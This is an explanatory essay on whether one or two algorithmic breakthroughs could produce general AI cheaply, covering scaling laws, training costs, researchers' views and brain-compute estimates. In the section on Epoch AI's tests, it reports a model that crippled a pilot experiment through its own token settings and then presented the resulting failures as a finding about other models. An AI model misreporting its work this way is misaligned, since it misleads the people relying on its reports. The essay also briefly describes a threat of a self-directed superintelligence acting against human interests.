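# Whether one or two algorithmic breakthroughs could produce general AI, and how cheaper training would spread superhuman models

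## The claim, and the terms needed to assess it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The companies trying to build it mostly train large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data, using very large numbers of specialised chips. The biggest companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, which few organisations can afford. Some researchers think these costs are high because the current method is inefficient, and that one or two new ideas would produce AGI with a small fraction of today's computing. They think many more people could then train or run systems better than any human.

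That view joins four claims into a chain:

1. Current methods lack one or two important ideas.
2. With those ideas, general AI would need far less computing to train.
3. Many actors could then build it, or get hold of it.
4. That would be dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), holds all four. He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. He guesses that an AI with that core could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of actors could then train a superintelligence, and he expects the result to be catastrophic unless someone first works out how to make such a system safe. He bases the computing figure on his opinions about what the brain computes and does not defend it in that essay. He estimates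 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to improve smoothly into superintelligence.

Others accept only part of the chain of claims. They can believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect that idea to run on the world's largest computers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, according to the podcast summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). His laboratory was probably one of the two largest users of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

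### What "general" and "superhuman" leave open

A superhuman model outperforms the best humans, either in one named field or across most fields. By December 2026 the gap between those two meanings was wide. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, though humans still set the research agenda. Even the leading models have uneven strengths. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both declared that month that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or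 a test. Hassabis, who defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Byrnes sets a more practical bar, which is an AI that can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Big models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have over a trillion. Developers set them in stages, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

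In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

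A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives rewards for them. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a checker. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

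All of this takes arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training run. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.) In pretraining each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the guess and four to work out the adjustments, so

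training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Error against compute

Before paying for a large run, developers want to know what it will buy. They train many small models, plot the error of each against the compute it used, and fit a curve. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law. The simplest version, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

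error = floor + A × C^(−α),

where C is compute and A and α are numbers that come out of the fit. "Error" here measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. The floor is the part that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

The best-known fit comes from a 2022 study of more than 400 models, which tested it by training a model called Chinchilla. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce its coefficients. If a developer always splits the compute budget optimally between model size and data, those coefficients give a single curve with a floor of 1.69 and an α of about 0.15. The middle column below is calculated from that curve, and the right-hand column shows a hypothetical method that needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given error.

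| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Same, with the imaginary method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10²³ | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about ninety times the compute. This is why frontier models are so expensive to train and why a better method could be worth so much.

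The curve describes error at predicting text, and the table doesn't show how low that error must be before a model could run a company. The curve also applies to only one family of methods. Byrnes expects the missing idea to be a very different learning algorithm, so he considers today's curves irrelevant to it. If he is right about that, the curves are not evidence for or against his thousandfold saving.

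The Chinchilla law also assumes that every training token is new to the model, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, whereas in practice developers often train on the same text several times. Repeated tokens take as much compute as new ones, but models tend to learn less from them. Data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data regardless of compute, is therefore separate from compute efficiency. A method could let a model learn far more from each book and still require more compute to do so.

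### Measuring how much better a method is

The imaginary method in the table has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, which means the old method would need ten times the compute to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for improvements that developers add after pretraining. They take a model's score with the improvement, estimate how much training compute a model without it would need to get the same score, and divide that estimate by the training compute actually used. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The same improvement may not help on a different test. Learning to use a calculator, for example, makes a model better at arithmetic but not at history.

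An algorithmic advance is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute used, so a single number can't fully describe that gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute because the advantage of some methods grows with the compute budget. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reads the paper's curves as showing a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

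Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The usual estimates are several-fold a year, but Ho thinks much of that comes from better data, so the name is a little misleading.

### Three things "cheap" can mean

People who say that AI will become cheap may have any of three costs in mind, and the costs do not move together.

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of such a run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On the chips Denain and Wu assume, running at a quarter of peak speed and renting for $2 an hour, that run would cost about $1.3 million. With the thousandfold saving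 Byrnes has in mind, it would cost about $1,300.

Developers usually spend much more on research before the final training run than on the run itself, because they also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. So a $1,300 training run could follow a very expensive search. Followers who learn what worked can skip much of that search, so the first developer's costs are a poor guide to theirs. Byrnes expects even the search to be short once the new approach begins to look impressive, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work left before superintelligence.

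The third cost is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers or actions. Each token the model reads or writes takes roughly two operations per parameter, so small models are cheap to run, and developers will spend extra on training to get one. Meta's Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than Chinchilla, but it needs almost nine times fewer operations per token. One person's use of a model costs little, but serving a billion people is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference.

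### Why no link implies the next

If each of the four claims in the chain has an 80% chance of being true, supposing the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. That is reason enough to examine the claims one at a time, but there are also specific ways for one claim to be true and the next false.

A new idea may add a missing ability without making training cheaper, and it may increase costs. Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. On one benchmark, this improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. If the missing ability is, say, continuing to learn after release, the idea that supplies it could leave the cost of pretraining unchanged and add a new cost for every user.

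Cheap training would not necessarily let many developers build general AI. Suppose an idea made training no cheaper at 10²² FLOP but a thousand times cheaper at 10²⁶. General AI might then cost far less than anyone had forecast and still be too expensive for a university laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past algorithmic progress did favour developers with more compute, although their experiments were small and they extrapolated a long way to reach the largest gains. Whoever finds the idea may also keep it secret. Developers also have to test whether an idea works at scale before relying on it, and Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) counts this as an advantage for the laboratories with the most chips.

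Access can also become wide without training becoming cheaper. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, paying only for inference and any further training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) stresses that the developer cannot take the parameters back. Access can also widen through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of the stronger model's ability for less compute. Somebody must build the stronger model first, so distillation helps followers much more than it helps the leader. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for the general spread of a capability from its first developers to many others.

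Whether wide access would be dangerous depends on what the systems can do and who has better ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their stronger models defensively, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They doubt this would work in every field, because some, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker. Byrnes is mainly afraid of a system that pursues its own aims against human interests, which a single builder could create without wide access. Tens of thousands of builders would make such a system harder to prevent, because a government could watch every large data centre and still miss the builder who creates it.

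## What current AI systems are said to lack

Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). The candidates he named were continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the text or other data a model can take in at one time), and long-term reasoning and planning. He said it is not yet clear whether scaling up existing ideas will supply these abilities, but if pushed, he would bet that something new is needed.

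Hassabis has given other answers. In an interview a year earlier with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent hypotheses as missing, but did not say how many breakthroughs were needed. In December 2025 he told Mike Allen of the news site Axios that AGI needed one or two (summarised in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*). *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 he told Bloomberg it might be "a small handful, less than five", and gave even odds that transformers alone would be enough. He gave similar odds to Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saying that extending existing techniques might solve the open problems, or that it might take one or two big ideas (*딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory,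 과학의 미래*, in Korean).

Hassabis thinks there is about a 50% chance that no breakthroughs are missing, and he divides the rest among roughly one to four missing breakthroughs. This is a much weaker claim than "AGI needs one or two breakthroughs".

His bar for AGI is also unusually high. He wants a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, sets a lower bar. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asks for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Because their bars differ, Mollick could be right about Fable even if Hassabis is right about the missing breakthroughs.

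### Additions to language models, or a replacement for them

Hassabis is sure that large foundation models, such as Google's Gemini, will be a key component of the first AGI. In his view, the missing ideas would be added to such a model, so they might not make training cheaper.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to replace language models as the route to human-level AI. He left Meta in November 2025 to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that LeCun thinks language models succeeded because "language is easy" and will never reach humanlike intelligence. Like Byrnes, LeCun expects a very different kind of system, which could cost far more or far less to train than today's models.

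Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds a view closer to LeCun's than to Hassabis's. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people write rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. He wants systems that learn continually from experience, with no separate training phase before release. He objects to the main source of today's models' knowledge, not just to their lack of continual learning.

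Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, objects mainly to the faith in scale. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him on whether a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything: "I don't think that's true." The remark comes from a November 2025 interview with Patel, in which he argued that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but later has a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. Some start-ups are now working on one part of this problem, learning from less data.

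Their view is common among researchers. For a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and about 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, but it doesn't support "one or two" breakthroughs in particular, since a respondent who thought AGI needed twenty new ideas would have given the same answer. The respondents also answered before most results from reasoning training had appeared.

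### Continual learning

A released language model doesn't normally learn from its work, because its parameters stay fixed. If it works out how a company keeps its accounts, that information is stored only as text in its context window, or as notes that other software saves and feeds back to it later. Tan called such arrangements stopgaps, and Hassabis agreed.

A model could keep learning by training on whatever it encounters at work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*. An old skill works whenever *a* + *b* = 2, and the model has learned *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. A new skill works when *a* = 3, regardless of *b*. Training on the new skill moves *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the model loses the old skill. Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have given it both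 skills, but training had no way to find that answer because the new data contained nothing about the old skill.

Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones. That would lead the imaginary model to the right answer, but with a real one it means paying to train on old material again at every update. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in 2017. They estimated how much the old skill depends on each parameter, then penalised changes to the important ones:

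total loss = error on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. In the two-parameter example, the penalty only limits how far *a* moves. Nothing pushes *b* towards −1, so the model keeps more of the old skill by learning less of the new one. Large networks have far more room to fit new skills around old ones, but the same trade-off appears when the skills share parameters.

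A deployed model also has to learn from the right things. In a board game, the final score shows whether the moves were good, but an office assistant may never get feedback on whether its advice was right, and some of its users will be wrong or lying. Hassabis considers AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, some of the best past work on this problem, but he doesn't know whether its methods will carry over to the real world. He described Personal Intelligence, a feature Google released in January 2026, as "baby steps" because he wants something deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. He told Kantrowitz that the technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet".

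### Long-term memory

Memory and continual learning overlap, but solving one wouldn't necessarily solve the other. A system might be able to retrieve every conversation it ever had and still be no better at its job than on its first day.

One of the two main ways current systems remember is by keeping material in the context window, where the model has all of it available. The computation this takes grows quickly, because a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Hassabis has pointed out that a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant would need 24 million tokens to watch an eight-hour working day and well over a hundred million to watch a working week.

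The alternative is to store old material outside the model and search it when needed. The search usually looks for passages that resemble the current request, so it misses important ones that don't. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant for Friday's team dinner. The relevant fact is in a three-month-old message, in which a colleague said they had missed a meeting because they went to hospital after eating peanuts. A search for restaurants or for Friday may well not find that message.

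Hassabis wants a system to store what is important and drop the rest, as he says the brain does. His doctoral research was about how the hippocampus, a part of the brain central to memory, fits new knowledge into what a person already knows. He told Tan that the brain replays important experiences during sleep and learns from them. An artificial version would have to judge importance when storing information, but the peanut message didn't look important when it arrived.

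### World models and planning

A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action. It is a function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns the next state or a set of likely next states. A system with a good world model can plan before it acts by running many sequences of actions through the model and choosing the one with the best predicted result. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, planned in roughly this way. It could use the rules of Go to work out exactly what position would follow each move, but nobody can write down such rules for what happens in a kitchen.

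LeCun thinks language models cannot build the world models they need. At Davos, he said he couldn't imagine an agent working without being able to predict the consequences of its actions. He pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam, but there are still no domestic robots or "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. His company plans to build systems that learn world models from video. A system that predicts every pixel has to work on details such as how each leaf on a tree will move, which nobody can predict and a planner seldom needs. LeCun's systems instead turn each scene into a more abstract description and predict the next description.

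Hassabis agrees that AGI needs world models, but he thinks they are already appearing inside generative AI. Google's Veo can produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video, and he takes this as a sign that it has learned some intuitive physics, though he admits the physics isn't accurate. Realistic video is also only indirect evidence that a model can plan, since a clip can look right to a viewer even if it misrepresents how hard a robot should grip a glass.

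Errors also accumulate over long plans. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the plan, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, compared with 90% at 99.9% reliability. This calculation assumes that the system never notices a mistake, but real systems can often repair their errors, especially in programming, where running the code may reveal them. Some apparent inability to plan could therefore be unreliability, which developers might reduce gradually without a breakthrough.

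There is also recent evidence that language models can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that a system has never seen. The system gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. To do well, it must learn from little experience and plan with what it has learned. The games are much simpler than a kitchen, so LeCun could still be right about robots. But the result makes it hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions at all.

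### The case that present methods are enough

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, shared a stage with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, he described a loop in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves, and he thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He acknowledged that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. Even so, he found it very hard to see how models with Nobel-level ability across many fields could be more than a few years away.

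His argument doesn't require today's methods to be complete. If AI systems get good enough at research to find whatever is missing, the gap only causes a delay. Hassabis replied that nobody knows whether AI can keep improving itself without human involvement. He also noted that programming and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science because a computer can check the answers, while a prediction in chemistry may need an experiment to test it.

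The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence for Amodei's side. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

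Hardly anyone had expected this so soon, which shows how poorly people have judged what current methods can't do. Experienced forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

It is less clear whether the proof shows the kind of creativity that Hassabis says is missing. In March Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied something like that, it would be close to what Hassabis has in mind. But *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, moving from a simpler setting to one where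 two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians also cannot yet say how new the ideas are. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The conjecture itself came from Bernhard Riemann, and Hassabis's test is whether a system can come up with one that good.

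The proof refutes the cruder view that language models can only recombine routine arguments and will stall on very hard problems. It is much weaker evidence that the same methods will produce a competent office worker.

### Results on ordinary work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in November 2026 met that standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

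*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, which used slightly older models, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a crowded chart that communicated badly.

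These models had plenty of knowledge and technical skill, but did worst at open-ended judgement and at picking up a pattern from examples, which resembles Hassabis's complaint that models can't learn well from a few cases. This is strange given the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score. One explanation is that a player eventually finds out whether a guess in a game was right, while reading a crowded chart provides no such feedback.

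These failures don't necessarily mean that current systems lack an ingredient. Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. AI had failed every task when Anson Ho ran an earlier version of the test in February. Scores have also risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which has since been superseded. A score of 15.8% is low, but the sixfold rise suggests that current methods haven't reached their limit.

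The 2026 evidence is consistent with two explanations. One is that models lack something that mathematics and games don't require, and won't be able to do the remaining tasks until somebody finds it. The other is that ordinary work is just harder to practise and grade than mathematics, so the same methods will work on it too, but later.

### What counts as one breakthrough

It is hard to say how many breakthroughs are missing without a rule for counting the ones researchers have already made. A historian could reasonably count the transformer, the usual example of a single big idea, as one breakthrough or four. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 built on attention, a technique that lets a model weigh the relevance of different words and that others had applied to translation in 2014. They also used residual connections from 2015 and layer normalisation from 2016, which make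 deep networks easier to train. Their own step was to drop the older components that processed words one at a time and rely on attention instead.

Scaling laws are a different sort of advance. They helped developers justify the cost of larger models but gave models no new ability. The Chinchilla study later corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. Scaling laws would rank near the top of a list of discoveries that changed the field, even though they are not a mechanism that models lacked.

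Reasoning training is also hard to classify as either a new breakthrough or an extension of existing methods. Researchers showed in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and the basic mathematics for reinforcing successful outputs dates from the early 1990s. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, showed how much developers could gain by applying reinforcement learning to long chains of reasoning. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* treats reasoning models as a major new advance, and asks where the field would be if people had decided three years earlier that no more advances were needed. Someone who thinks present methods are enough can reply that o1 was still a transformer trained with known techniques.

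The newest models don't settle the matter either. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which usually means that a model passes its data through some of its layers more than once. If such a system eventually met Hassabis's definition of AGI, people could still disagree about whether scaling had been enough or looping was the missing breakthrough.

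A stricter count is possible in principle. An advance made since 2026 would count as a breakthrough if no affordable amount of extra compute could make up for removing it from the first system that meets an agreed definition of AGI. Each advance would be tested separately, with the others left in place. An advance that only saves compute wouldn't count unless the extra compute needed to replace it was unaffordable. One problem with this rule is that it can miss necessary advances. If two advances can substitute for each other, removing either one does no harm, so neither counts, although the system needs at least one of them.

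With any such rule, "one or two" would be too high if a system reached the agreed bar using only today's methods and more compute, and too low if developers added working forms of continual learning and world modelling and the system still couldn't do what Hassabis requires. To test for the hardest part, he has suggested training a system only on the physics known in 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at what Einstein published in 1905. Success would be very impressive, but failure would be harder to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1901 than the trillions of tokens developers use to train today's models.

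Results on ordinary work will probably be informative sooner. If scores on Epoch AI's tasks and the Remote Labor Index keep rising towards human level over generations of models that differ only in scale and small refinements, the case for a missing breakthrough gets weaker. If scores level off for several generations while training compute keeps growing, then jump when someone introduces a new method, that method will count as at least one of the breakthroughs Hassabis describes.

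## The human brain as evidence that less computing could suffice

People learn on the job, plan years ahead and remember what matters, all abilities that Hassabis finds missing in AI. The human brain does this on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. People who expect general AI to become cheap often start from this fact, because it means a general learner can run on so little power.

Byrnes makes this argument at length in *Foom & Doom 1*, beginning with how general the brain is. Natural selection shaped it for life on the African savannah, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot will usually get much better at it within a few hours.

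He then argues that the design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the human genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, according to Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An adult brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would hold only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, far too little to specify each one. The genome has to encode a way of growing and learning, and the brain must learn the rest from experience. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so whatever change made science possible was probably small.

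Byrnes's most specific claim is that the whole cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is the main source of human intelligence. The cortex contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Seeing, talking and planning all come from one method applied to different inputs if he is right, and a machine that used the method could learn all three. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, he can still argue from the size of the genome, which has to hold the design of the whole brain.

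Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would let a programmer write software that could reason and found companies, but the existing simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm exists and nobody has worked it out. Estimating how much computing it would take to train requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

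### A human lifetime in FLOP

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, also for Open Philanthropy, describes four ways of making that estimate. He puts the most weight on counting signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike along its branches to its synapses, so the number of spikes arriving at synapses is a rough measure of the brain's activity:

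10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

A simple model of a synapse needs about one arithmetic operation each time a signal arrives. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case real synapses do something more complicated, and gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks the computation needed to model how neurons change during learning probably fits within the same range, although he is less sure of that.

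He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are rough guesses. The more than 30 experts he consulted disagreed, and his other methods give very different numbers. For instance, he gets 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ when he takes neural networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina and scales them up to the whole brain. He is also estimating an amount that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which may have more than it needs.

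Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on his central estimate a brain growing from birth to full adult ability performs

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-4, trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes of this kind. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. At the rental price and chip speed that Denain and Wu assume, one lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

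Carlsmith's central estimate therefore suggests that thousands of companies and many universities could afford to train general AI if they had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain. Byrnes's much lower numbers are needed only for the more extreme claim that a single person could train it at home.

### Training on one gaming card

Byrnes expects one gaming card to be enough both to train a human-level AI and to run it at human speed. His thousandfold reduction is relative to GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, a fiftieth of the lifetime figure above. Spread over 10⁹ seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

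He gave his reasons for a low estimate in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the evidence favours 10¹⁴ synapses over 10¹⁵, and an average firing rate closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1. He also accepts counting one operation each time a spike arrives at a synapse, because some models of synapses amount to a few logical ANDs and ORs. Those choices alone lower the estimate for the brain to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

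Byrnes then argues that a computer wouldn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. For example, the Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly struggled to run its games at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. By analogy, Byrnes would cut the estimate for the brain by "maybe a factor of 100", though he says he gives no justification for this number.

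The table shows what different estimates imply. The gaming card is Nvidia's RTX 4090, which Byrnes used as his example. It performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed.

| Brain's computing (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Cost to rent | Time on one RTX 4090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹² (Byrnes, after the cut of 100) | 10²¹ | $2,200 | 5 months |
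| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | $22,000 | 4 years |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10²³ | $220,000 | 38 years |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | 380 years |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | $220 million | 38,000 years |

Byrnes suggests that training on one card might take "many months", but his figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take the card more than seven years. The card is several times faster than that calculation assumes at the low-precision matrix arithmetic that neural networks mostly use, which removes much of the discrepancy. He also expects that researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which at peak speed would finish in about three weeks.

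The estimate for the brain matters much more. The claim about a single card depends on Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100, or something close to it. Without that factor, his own upper bound implies decades of training on that card. But if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, about 380 of these cards could still complete the training in a year. That is too many for a bedroom, but a tiny cluster by the AI industry's standards.

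Byrnes has also given odds only for a weaker claim. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Running such an AI is much easier than training it. A graphics card that can only just run a human-level mind in real time would need 30 years to train one from infancy. Byrnes expects an AI to learn at least 100 times faster than a person, partly by gathering experience in many copies at once. A single card could achieve that speed only if the algorithm used a small fraction of the card's capacity.

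### The lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor

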